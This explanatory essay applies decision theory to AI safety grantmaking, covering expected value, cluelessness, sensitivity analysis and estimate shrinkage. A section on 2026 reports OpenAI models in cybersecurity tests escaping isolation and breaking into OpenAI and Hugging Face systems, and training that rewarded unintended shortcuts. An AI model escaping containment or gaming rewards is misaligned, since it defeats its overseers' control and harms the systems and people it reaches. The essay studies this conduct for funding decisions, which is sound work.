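# How funders should update on arguments about the value of AI safety spending

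## The funder's problem and the ideas it rests on

AI safety spending pays for technical research, security, policy advice and the training of new researchers, all meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Funders often can't easily tell whether a grant for such work does good, and some grants may do harm. Decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies choice under uncertainty, can help funders in this position, especially when someone argues that the work is worth slightly more or less than they had thought.

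Suppose a foundation has $1 million to grant. It can fund an AI safety programme or fall back on something with a long record, such as a health charity. Its staff measure the good a grant does in units, and they put the fallback at 8. They cannot settle on a figure for the programme. On the most pessimistic reading the evidence allows, the grant is worth -10 units, so the world would be better off if the foundation kept the money. On the most optimistic reading, it is worth +30. Each figure is already an average over many ways events could go, so the gap between them comes from doubt about how the programme works and what it leads to.

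Now a colleague argues that the programme is worth 3 units more than everyone thought. The foundation could also hear an argument that it is worth 3 units less. Either argument may well be sound, but neither bears on the questions that made the range so wide. Accepting one shifts every figure in the range by 3 units without narrowing it. The range becomes -7 to +33 or -13 to +27, and the fallback's 8 is still inside it.

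Real funders make this choice with much larger sums. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grantmaker backed mainly by the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts total support for its alignment research grants at £27 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has promised at least $1 billion for 2026, but that money also covers health, jobs and community programmes, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A digest from the summer of 2026, *ai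 safety funder bulletin*, includes a guess that about $250 million of the foundation's money will go to AI safety. The digest's estimates for all the funders it lists add up to roughly $1.8 billion for the year, with some double counting. These funders could also choose the fallback. Coefficient Giving has committed a total of $4.5 billion over three years to well-evidenced global health work, according to Reid (2026), *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

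### How a safety grant can do harm

The lower end of the range needs some defence because it implies that a grant to make AI safer could do harm, when the worst outcome would seem to be wasted money.

One problem for funders is that safety research and capability research overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a public warning about how powerful AI may become can draw in people who want to build it. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile of Tuna and Moskovitz, recounts that their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, when the laboratory said it was closely focused on safety. OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary two years later and has since become a public benefit corporation competing in the commercial AI race. To judge whether the grant sped up that race or bought some influence over how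 OpenAI behaved, one would have to know what OpenAI would have become without it.

Displacement can also do harm in less dramatic ways. Suppose a grantee uses a grant to hire a researcher who would otherwise have done work worth 12 units, and she does work worth 9 instead. The grantee's annual report will show 9 units of good, but the world has lost 3. A similar loss occurs when other donors see a large grant and decide they don't need to fund a better project in the same area.

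Safety work can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. A company whose model passes a weak test may release a system it would otherwise have held back, and legislators may put off a law because the test exists. Nobody has good figures for any of these effects, so a funder has little reason to assume that the value of safety spending can't be negative.

### Expected value and Bayes' rule

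The standard way to choose between options is to compare their expected values. An option's expected value is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A funder who finds the hopeful and gloomy readings equally likely calculates the programme's expected value as (0.5 × 30) + (0.5 × -10) = 10. This is more than 8, so the funder gives the programme the money, despite a one-half probability for the reading on which the grant does harm.

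Probabilities of this kind are degrees of belief, or credences, and they ought to change as evidence comes in. The prior is the credence a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. Suppose an outside reviewer submits a favourable report on the programme. The funder estimates that a reviewer would write such a report 46% of the time if the hopeful reading is right, and 34% of the time if the gloomy one is. The overall probability of a favourable report is then (0.5 × 0.46) + (0.5 × 0.34) = 0.40. The posterior probability of the hopeful reading is 0.23 / 0.40 = 0.575, and the programme's expected value rises from 10 to 13.

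If the two percentages are swapped, so that reviewers write this kind of report more often about bad programmes, the posterior falls to 0.425. The expected value falls to 7, below the fallback, so the funder spends the money elsewhere. The report is weak evidence, since it is only about a third likelier for a bad programme than for a good one, but it is enough to redirect the whole million.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

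An older and more general worry about choosing by consequences is that an act's effects continue for as long as there is a future, and people foresee only the first few. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this leaves us clueless, with no justified verdict on which option has the better total consequences. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguished two forms of the problem.

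Greaves's example of simple cluelessness is helping an old lady across the road. The help shifts both people's journeys by a few seconds, which shifts the journeys of many others and in time changes which children those others conceive. Everything those children go on to do is then a consequence of the help. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that these effects are unlikely to cancel out. When many independent steps, each up or down, are added together, the expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. So the net unforeseen effect, good or bad, is very probably much larger than the benefit of one safe crossing.

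They still give no reason to leave the old lady on the kerb. What guides a choice is expected value on the credences the chooser has at the time. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century there is a matching story, precisely as plausible, in which not helping does. Equal credence in each pair means that the unforeseen effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the safe crossing decides the matter. (A later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, disputes this, arguing that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.)

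Complex cluelessness, as Greaves defines it, arises when there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether more people would be good or bad. Foreign money for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These considerations are not symmetrical, and Greaves denies that inconclusive arguments for and against a claim oblige anyone to give it a credence of one half.

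AI safety grants clearly meet her conditions. A better method for controlling models might prevent a disaster, or it might lead developers to release models that nobody should release yet, and there is no common scale for comparing the two effects.

Greaves is unsure how much weight to give this. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people are not paralysed by such choices. She suggests that the paralysis some donors feel may be excessive, or that her three conditions do not capture what troubles them.

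### Deep uncertainty and sets of distributions

The economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, separated risk, where the chances are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Deep uncertainty is the severe form: the evidence does not fix one probability distribution, or even a full list of outcomes. (Gaps in the list raise a further problem, which philosophers call unawareness.)

An urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 illustrates the difference. It holds 90 balls, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A ticket that pays $100 on red has an expected value of $33.33. For the same ticket on black, the expected value could be anything from $0 to $66.67. A person with precise credences, meaning a single probability distribution, must still assign a probability to black, and will probably choose one third because there is no reason to favour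 black over yellow. The alternative is to keep every distribution that the evidence leaves open, from no black balls to sixty. Philosophers call such a set of distributions a representor. The foundation's view of its AI safety programme looks more like the bet on black, except that the foundation also lacks the known totals that limit the range of probabilities in the urn.

The argument for holding a set of probability distributions is that when the evidence does not favour one distribution over its neighbours, a person who singles one out claims to know more than she does. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, thinks a perfectly precise distribution over the indirect effects of bednets would badly understate how little we know. Greaves sets out the sceptic's reply that rationality requires definite credences, so each person should settle on some by whatever means and then maximise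 expected value. She allows that this reply may be right. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, attributes the problem to how fragile the credences are. A fragile credence, as opposed to a resilient one, would move a long way on further evidence or thought, and it can still be perfectly precise.

Mogensen concedes that sets also have a weakness, which is that nobody has a satisfactory account of how wide they should be. One proposal is to include every chance that the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose an urn holds coins of every possible bias, and each coin biased towards one side is matched by another equally biased towards the other. A coin drawn at random could have any bias, but your credence that it will land heads should be exactly one half. So the foundation cannot read the ends of its range, -10 and +30, straight off its evidence,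 and has to judge them much as it judges the midpoint.

### Indifference and incomparability

Two options can fail to rank in two different ways. One is a tie. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay. It should be indifferent between them, and any small improvement to one pile, such as an extra mouthful, would make that pile better. Similarly, a programme worth exactly 8 units ties with the fallback, so an argument worth a tenth of a unit is enough to settle the choice.

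Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The sign of this is insensitivity to mild sweetening, meaning that a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other. On Mogensen's formal account, an agent is indifferent between two options if their expected values are equal on every probability distribution in her set, and her preference is indeterminate if each option has the higher expected value on some of the distributions. The foundation's preference is indeterminate because the programme's expected value ranges from -10 to +30 and the fallback's is 8, and an extra 3 units would not change that.

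A range does not always have this effect. The value of a programme worth between 10 and 30 is very uncertain, but the programme is still better than a fallback worth 8.

Mogensen uses this apparatus to question whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which many donors regard as settled. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to children with critical illnesses, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation needed between $757 and $3,197 to achieve something as good as averting the death of a child under five. Mogensen argues that nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects. Some studies find that when fewer children die, births fall enough to offset the population growth, while others find that births fall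 too little to offset it. Either result has further effects on the environment and the pace of invention, and so perhaps on the risk of human extinction. Any effect on that risk matters enormously, since by one estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

Mogensen argues that when the evidence is this unclear, a reasonable set of probability distributions will contain at least one that favours Make-A-Wish. He combines this with maximality, the rule that one option is better than another only if it has higher expected value on every distribution in the set. Under that rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either the nets or Make-A-Wish. Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the set must be so wide and that he relies on intuition there. He defends maximality only as too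 plausible to rule out, and he is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are correct. But he extends the doubt to work aimed at the far future, including work on the dangers of AI, because we lack good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims.

If he is right about bednets, a health charity also has a wide range of possible values once all its consequences count, and the foundation's single figure of 8 suits only a funder who counts just the measurable benefits. But assuming the 8 is secure, should the colleague's argument change the grant?

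If a foundation has a precise estimate of 10, an argument worth 3 units against the programme lowers the estimate to 7, and the foundation funds the fallback instead. An argument in the programme's favour confirms the choice it had already made. A foundation with a range finds the options incomparable both before and after the argument. It then has to say that the argument is sound and concerns the programme it is considering, but gives it no reason to act differently. That may be tolerable for one argument. But a foundation that responds this way to each argument in turn could still be doing so after ten arguments in the programme's favour had added 30 units and lifted the whole range above the fallback.

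## Finding out what an argument bears on

The colleague's 3 units came with a stipulation that they left the reasons for doubt alone. Real arguments carry no such label, so the foundation's staff have to work out what each one changes. They can do it in four steps:

1. Write the value of the grant as a formula, with a separate parameter for each thing it depends on.
2. For each parameter, note the lowest and highest figures the evidence allows, and the reason for not settling on one.
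3. Find the parameter that the argument is about.
4. Accept the argument for the moment, recalculate the value of the grant across the whole range, and compare the new range with the old one.

The formula can be as short as the stakes multiplied by the reduction in the probability of harm. Suppose 100,000 units are at stake if advanced AI does catastrophic harm, and that $1 million for the programme could do anything from raising the probability of that harm by 0.01 percentage points to lowering it by 0.03. The value of spending the $1 million then ranges from -10 to +30 units. The only uncertainty in this example is how the money changes the probability.

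Now suppose the colleague argues that the programme will also produce free software, worth 3 units to hospitals whatever happens with AI. Every figure rises by 3. This is a shifting argument, one that moves expected value by about the same amount on every distribution in the set and leaves the spread unchanged.

Suppose instead the colleague shows that the programme can't raise the probability of catastrophe, perhaps because the grantee's work is of no use to anyone building AI. That rules out every distribution on which the grant does harm, so the range becomes 0 to +30. This is a narrowing argument because it reduces the spread by bearing on a reason for the uncertainty. Narrowing can also be bad news. If the colleague shows that the programme can't lower the probability by more than 0.01 points, the range shrinks to between -10 and +10.

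An argument can also widen the range. If the stakes turn out to be 50% larger, at 150,000 units, the range becomes -15 to +45. When safety work might backfire, learning that AI is more dangerous than expected leaves the foundation less sure what its grant is worth, because greater danger also makes the backfire worse. Yet anyone who learns this is likely to take it as a reason to fund safety work.

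The staff can also use break-even analysis to find the value a parameter would need for the programme to match the fallback. With 100,000 units at stake, the programme matches the fallback's 8 units if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.008 percentage points. With 150,000 at stake, 0.0053 points is enough. Higher stakes bring the break-even value closer to zero but never below it, and the foundation's range for this reduction starts at -0.01. So no argument about the stakes alone is enough to put the programme ahead of the fallback across the whole range.

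### A model with four outcomes

Most models have more parameters, which makes it harder to see which of them an argument affects. DiGiovanni's *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* contains a worked example for one branch of AI safety research, with four possible outcomes for the long-run future. In Rogue, AIs that have disempowered humanity lock in their values, and civilisation spreads into space under them. In Benevolent, relatively good humans do this instead, and in Malevolent, relatively bad humans do. Other is everything else, including possibilities nobody has thought of.

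The research has value only through the changes it makes to the probabilities of these outcomes. Writing Δp for a change in probability and V for the value of an outcome:

value of the research = Δp(Rogue) × V(Rogue) + Δp(Benevolent) × V(Benevolent) + Δp(Malevolent) × V(Malevolent) + Δp(Other) × V(Other)

DiGiovanni gives these ranges:

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
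| Rogue | -0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | -0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | follows from the other three | -0.5 to +0.1 |
| Other | -0.021 to +0.026 | -0.2 to +1.5 |

The probabilities of the four outcomes sum to one, so their changes must sum to zero, and the other three changes determine the change for Malevolent. The range for Rogue includes both a fall and a rise because the research might do what its supporters hope, or it might speed up AI development or make companies complacent. DiGiovanni says the exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point of the exercise, since nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

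DiGiovanni then picks six combinations from within these ranges. The letters are added here for reference.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δp Rogue | -0.020 | -0.020 | -0.005 | +0.005 | -0.002 | -0.002 |
| Δp Benevolent | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.0004 |
| Δp Other | +0.009 | +0.009 | -0.010 | -0.020 | 0 | +0.0016 |
| V Rogue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
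| V Benevolent | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| V Malevolent | -0.2 | -0.2 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| V Other | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.2 | -0.2 |
| Net value | +0.0058 | -0.0122 | +0.0005 | -0.0045 | +0.0010 | -0.0003 |

The first pair is easy to check by hand. In A, the changes for Rogue, Benevolent and Other add up to -0.001, so the probability of Malevolent must rise by 0.001. The products are:

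- Rogue: -0.020 × 0.7 = -0.0140
- Benevolent: 0.010 × 2.0 = +0.0200
- Malevolent: 0.001 × -0.2 = -0.0002
- Other: 0.009 × 0.0 = 0

The products sum to +0.0058. Case B differs only in that a benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, which lowers the second product to +0.0020 and the total to -0.0122. The research has the same effects in both cases, but in B a future under benevolent humans is worth less than one under rogue AIs, so preventing a takeover makes things worse.

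The other pairs concern what the research does to the probabilities. C and D differ over whether it makes Rogue less or more likely. In E and F it reduces the probability of Rogue by the same amount, but in F most of that probability goes to Other, which is worse than Rogue on these figures. DiGiovanni uses "outcome robustness" for whether the target is worth aiming at, which is the question in A and B, and "implementation robustness" for whether the work hits the target without doing too much damage elsewhere.

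The break-even for A is the value of a benevolent future at which the four products sum to zero. The other three products sum to -0.0142, so the research is worthwhile only if 0.010 × V(Benevolent) exceeds 0.0142, which requires V(Benevolent) to be above 1.42. DiGiovanni's range for this value, 0.2 to 2, includes the break-even, so the total could be positive or negative.

Suppose someone produces a shifting argument that adds 0.001 to the net value of every combination. That is a fair amount in this model, equal to the net value of E. F changes sign, from -0.0003 to +0.0007, but B and D stay negative, at -0.0112 and -0.0035. To make all six positive, the argument would have to add more than 0.0122, which is over twice the net value of the best combination.

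An argument about one parameter can have a much larger effect. Suppose a philosopher shows that a benevolent future is worth at least 1.5. Raising the value to 1.5 in every combination where it was lower makes all six combinations positive, though F is only about +0.0001.

That result still depends on the six combinations DiGiovanni chose. In all of them the research makes a benevolent future more likely, but the ranges also allow it to make one less likely, by up to 0.005. Changing A in that way, with the extra probability going to Other, gives a net value of -0.0217 when a benevolent future is worth 1.5 and -0.0242 when it is worth 2. The philosopher's argument now counts against the research, because the future that the research makes less likely is worth more.

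An argument's effect on the total equals the change in the parameter times whatever multiplies that parameter. An argument that raises the value of a benevolent future by 0.1 adds 0.001 to A and 0.00004 to F, and it lowers the total wherever the research makes that future less likely. An argument counts as a shifting argument only if the multiplier is about the same on every distribution in the set. Many arguments that seem simply to raise the value of safety work fail this test.

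### What sensitivity analysis can miss

Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and seeing how much the output changes. The simplest version changes one input at a time and holds the others constant.

Starting from A, for example, an analyst could move the value of a malevolent future across its whole range, from -0.5 to +0.1. The net value would rise only from +0.0055 to +0.0061, so the analyst might reasonably decide to stop thinking about malevolent futures. The same change from C would move the net value from -0.0015 to +0.0015, changing its sign. The effect is larger in C because the probability of a malevolent future rises by 0.005 there, compared with 0.001 in A. One-at-a-time analysis takes little effort and is easy to explain, but its results hold only near the starting point, and it can miss inputs that matter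 only in combination.

Global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together, usually by drawing thousands of combinations at random, and catches what the simpler method misses. But the analyst has to give each input a probability distribution, and under deep uncertainty nobody knows which one to use. If 70% of the runs favour a grant, that figure reflects both the evidence and how the analyst set the ranges. A funder who holds a set of distributions would need to repeat the analysis with several of them and check whether the answer changes.

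Both methods also take the formula as given, so if it omits a way the grant could do harm, varying the inputs won't reveal it.

### How much should society spend?

The economist Charles Jones illustrates all of this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), where he uses a model to estimate what share of GDP would be worth giving up to make human extinction from AI less likely. People in the model consume less now to reduce a one-time risk that arrives after ten years. They care only about their own lives, which Jones values at $10 million each, in line with the figures that US agencies use. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

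On these assumptions Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. He then varies the inputs one at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| A life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |

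Every case Jones tries this way comes out above 5%, which makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. When he runs 10 million random combinations, the average is still high, at 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs the best amount to spend is nothing. Setting the last two inputs in the table to 20%, for instance, brings the answer to zero. The result also depends heavily on the ranges he chooses. When he lets the risk reach 10% instead of 2%, the share of runs with no spending falls to 12.8%.

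The paper has its own break-even condition. Spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years until the risk arrives. WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a fraction of one year's GDP. It combines the size of the risk, the value of a life and the share of the risk that spending can remove. The baseline figures give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending is one-fifth as effective, the product falls to 0.6 and society should spend nothing. The break-even value of ξ is about one-sixth.

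A funder with an alternative needs a stricter test. The 1 on the right-hand side stands for what people would get from consuming the dollar themselves. If the alternative produces $5 of benefit per dollar, the product has to be more than 5.

The March 2025 version of the paper also seems to have a problem with its units. By Jones's own reckoning, people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to be rid of all the removable risk. Yet 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The formula appears to count the cost of one year's lost consumption when people give up ten. Counting all ten reduces the 3 to about 0.3, and then the best amount to spend is zero even at the baseline. A year's GDP would have to remove roughly 80% of the removable risk, instead of the assumed half, before the first dollar paid for itself. (The 80% comes from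 the model's exact formula, because the short version above becomes inaccurate when ξ is high.)

Whichever way one counts, the factor most in doubt is ξ, the share of the risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. A given percentage change in any of the factors has the same effect on the product, but ξ has the least support. Government agencies have long used figures for the value of a life, and Jones can cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He offers no data for ξ and uses a half as his baseline. He writes in his abstract that the case for spending depends on how effective it is.

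Jones also assumes that more spending may fail to reduce the risk but never increases it, so none of his 10 million runs corresponds to DiGiovanni's negative combinations or the foundation's -10. An advocate who brings Jones's figures to the foundation has an argument about how much is at stake, which supports more spending only if the foundation already believes that its money helps.

### Four arguments from 2026

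For most arguments about AI safety spending, it helps to ask separately whether they bear on the size of the problem, how much the money achieves, or whether it does good or harm. Many bear on more than one.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and says that preventing a repeat will take sustained investment in alignment and control. The incident is good evidence about the size of the problem, because it shows that current systems can take dangerous actions that no human directed. It is much weaker evidence about what another $1 million would achieve, because the work can be necessary even if a particular grant wouldn't get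 it done.

Some of the details do bear on the effect of money, and they don't all favour the same grants. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Another team had noticed warning signs a month earlier. Better detection tools would have done little good if nobody acted on what they detected, so the case for funding outside scrutiny looks stronger than the case for more detectors. But OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended means, and technical research might well fix such a fault.

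The incident also has some bearing on whether safety work does more good than harm. OpenAI runs these tests to decide what safeguards its models need, so an activity meant to make AI safer led to the break-in. For a foundation considering a grant for similar tests, the report is evidence that more is at stake and that the work could do harm in another way. The foundation should probably widen its range of estimates for the grant's value.

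The argument that AI can now do much of the research itself mainly concerns the effect of money. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the score and tried again. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

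The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

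An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, against the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the people. They ran five agents on each fault for at most 48 hours, which comes to $960 per fault before the cost of processors. At that price, a fault that somebody already knows how to measure hardly needs a $1 million grant. The paper makes a grant to pay people for that kind of work look worse, and a grant to develop new measurements look better. The agents need a test to aim at, and Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. They didn't test whether the fixes last through extensive further training either. A foundation could use the paper to narrow its estimate of how well known faults respond to treatment. It would still be unsure how much those faults contribute to the risk of catastrophe. (Two of the three researchers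 have ties to Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's models.)

Shorter timelines, meaning forecasts that dangerous AI systems will arrive sooner, make the problem more urgent, so people usually cite them as a reason to spend more, but they also leave less time for the money to work. Jones's results show both effects, even if one doubts the absolute figures. When the risk is five years away instead of ten, the best annual spending rises from 15.8% to 16.9% of GDP. Because the spending lasts half as long, the total falls from 158% to about 85% of a year's GDP, and the share of the removable risk that it removes falls from 67% to 44%.

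How much a short timeline affects a grant's value depends on how quickly the grant takes effect. If the foundation's programme trains new researchers, a short timeline may mean that most of them arrive too late to do much good or harm. If this cuts every effect of the programme to a quarter, its possible value shrinks from between -10 and +30 to between -2.5 and +7.5. The fallback, worth 8, is then better whatever probabilities the foundation assigns to the outcomes, so the foundation can choose it without knowing whether the programme would have helped or hurt.

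The claim that safety work speeds up AI capabilities bears on the sign of the effect, because in DiGiovanni's model it is one reason the probability of Rogue could rise. Chen and colleagues provide some recent evidence on this. In one experiment, an AI agent wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's commercial models, that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on a safety audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Alignment training that takes less time and data is good news if it makes released models safer. But if it lets a company release a more powerful model sooner, some of the benefit goes toward faster AI progress rather than safety. Chen and colleagues also worry that automated research could improve alignment more slowly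 than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

How much a foundation should update on an argument depends on what its estimate already included. If the staff set the bottom of their range at -10 partly because safety research might speed up AI, a colleague who raises that possibility again has told them nothing new. A mechanism they had overlooked could push the bottom below -10. Evidence that the grantee's past work had not changed when companies released their models would be more useful, because it would rule out some of the distributions under which the grant does harm.

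## How far to move a single best estimate

Once the staff know what an argument bears on, they have to decide how far to update on it. This is easiest for a foundation with precise credences, which can name one best estimate of the programme's value. In the earlier example, the foundation lowered its estimate from 10 to 7, by the full 3 units the argument was worth, but usually it should move by less than the full amount.

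### Weighing an estimate against the prior

Suppose the staff know roughly what similar grants have achieved. Before studying the programme, they expect it to be worth 4 units, with a standard deviation of 5. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean. An analyst then builds a rough model that values the programme at 30 units, the top of the foundation's range. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 15.

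Call the programme's true value v, the prior mean m and its standard deviation s. Call the estimate x and the standard deviation of its error e. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possible v is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate x if v is true. When both distributions are normal, that product is

exp(−(v − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x − v)² / 2e²)

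Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and two quadratics in v add up to another quadratic, so the posterior is a bell curve too. Its mean lies at its peak, where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

(m − v) / s² + (x − v) / e² = 0

Solving for v gives

posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The updated best estimate is the average of the prior mean and the new estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the standard deviation squared). Statisticians call the pull towards the prior mean "shrinkage".

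For the foundation, the prior's weight is 1/25 = 0.04 and the estimate's is 1/225 = 0.0044, so the prior gets 90% of the total and the estimate 10%. The posterior mean is (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 30) = 6.6. The foundation should therefore choose the fallback, which is worth 8, even though its model's estimate for the programme is 30.

If the colleague finds that the analyst undercounted the researchers the programme would train, correcting the mistake raises the estimate to 45 and leaves the error unchanged. If the colleague instead finds much better evidence for the analyst's assumptions, the estimate stays at 30 but the error falls to 5.

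| | Estimate | Error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's first model | 30 | 15 | 10% | 6.6 |
| Correction raises the estimate | 45 | 15 | 10% | 8.1 |
| Better evidence cuts the error | 30 | 5 | 50% | 17 |

The correction adds 15 units to the estimate but only 1.5 to the foundation's view. That is just enough to put the programme ahead of the fallback, since the break-even estimate is 44. The better evidence adds 10.4 units to the foundation's view without changing the estimate. A smaller improvement in the evidence would also be enough, because the programme overtakes the fallback once the error falls below about 11.7. But when the staff commission a study, they shouldn't count on the estimate staying at 30. They currently expect a new independent measurement to be 6.6 on average, so better evidence will probably lower the estimate.

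The estimate of 45 replaces the 30 because it comes from the same model with one mistake corrected, so the foundation still has only one measurement. If the staff entered both figures into the formula as independent estimates, they would get 10.1 and think the case for the programme is much stronger than it is.

The free software is worth 3 units to hospitals. If that value is certain and neither the prior nor the model allowed for it, the posterior mean rises by the full 3 units, from 6.6 to 9.6. But if past grants produced similar side benefits, the prior already covers them and the 3 units belong in the estimate, where they raise the posterior mean by 0.3, to 6.9. So the foundation can't tell whether to fund the programme until it knows what its prior includes.

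### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky set out this argument for donors in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Karnofsky was criticizing donors who multiply several rough guesses together, admit that the result is unreliable, and use it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

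Unbiased estimates of a programme truly worth 10 will average 10, but programmes with an estimate of 30 may not be worth 30 on average. Under the foundation's prior, ordinary programmes are so much more common than excellent ones that most estimates of 30 are overestimates of ordinary programmes.

Karnofsky compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Almost everyone would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Three 5-star reviews then produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. The foundation's prior works the same way, and has as much weight as nine estimates as good as the analyst's.

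The most surprising result concerns extravagant claims. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose someone claims that an action is worth X, on grounds so poor that the error is also X. The formula then gives

X / (X² + 1)

After the adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Past a certain point, claiming more makes the action look worse. Karnofsky applied this to the argument that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success is enough. He also thought that cautious-looking discounts missed the problem, because multiplying an estimate by 1% cuts it equally whether the evidence is good or terrible, and a large enough claim will still look good.

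He also worried that, in practice, accepting rough estimates at face value would reward charities for announcing a high theoretical figure and saying little about how their work is going. Nobody could justify the cost of checking an option that looked far better than the rest on thin evidence, even though checking matters most in that case.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, commented that Karnofsky had conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Ord is surely right that shrinkage is a way of calculating expected value correctly. Amodei replied that the practical point still applies generally, because explicit calculations are often too hard to do well and people tend to forget the caveats once numbers are written down.

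### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among several options adds to the problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to deliver less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high, and that error adds nothing to what the money achieves.

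In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so choosing that option leads to an average overestimate of 0.85. The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate, but it shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported. In their correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to a faulty simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally printed.

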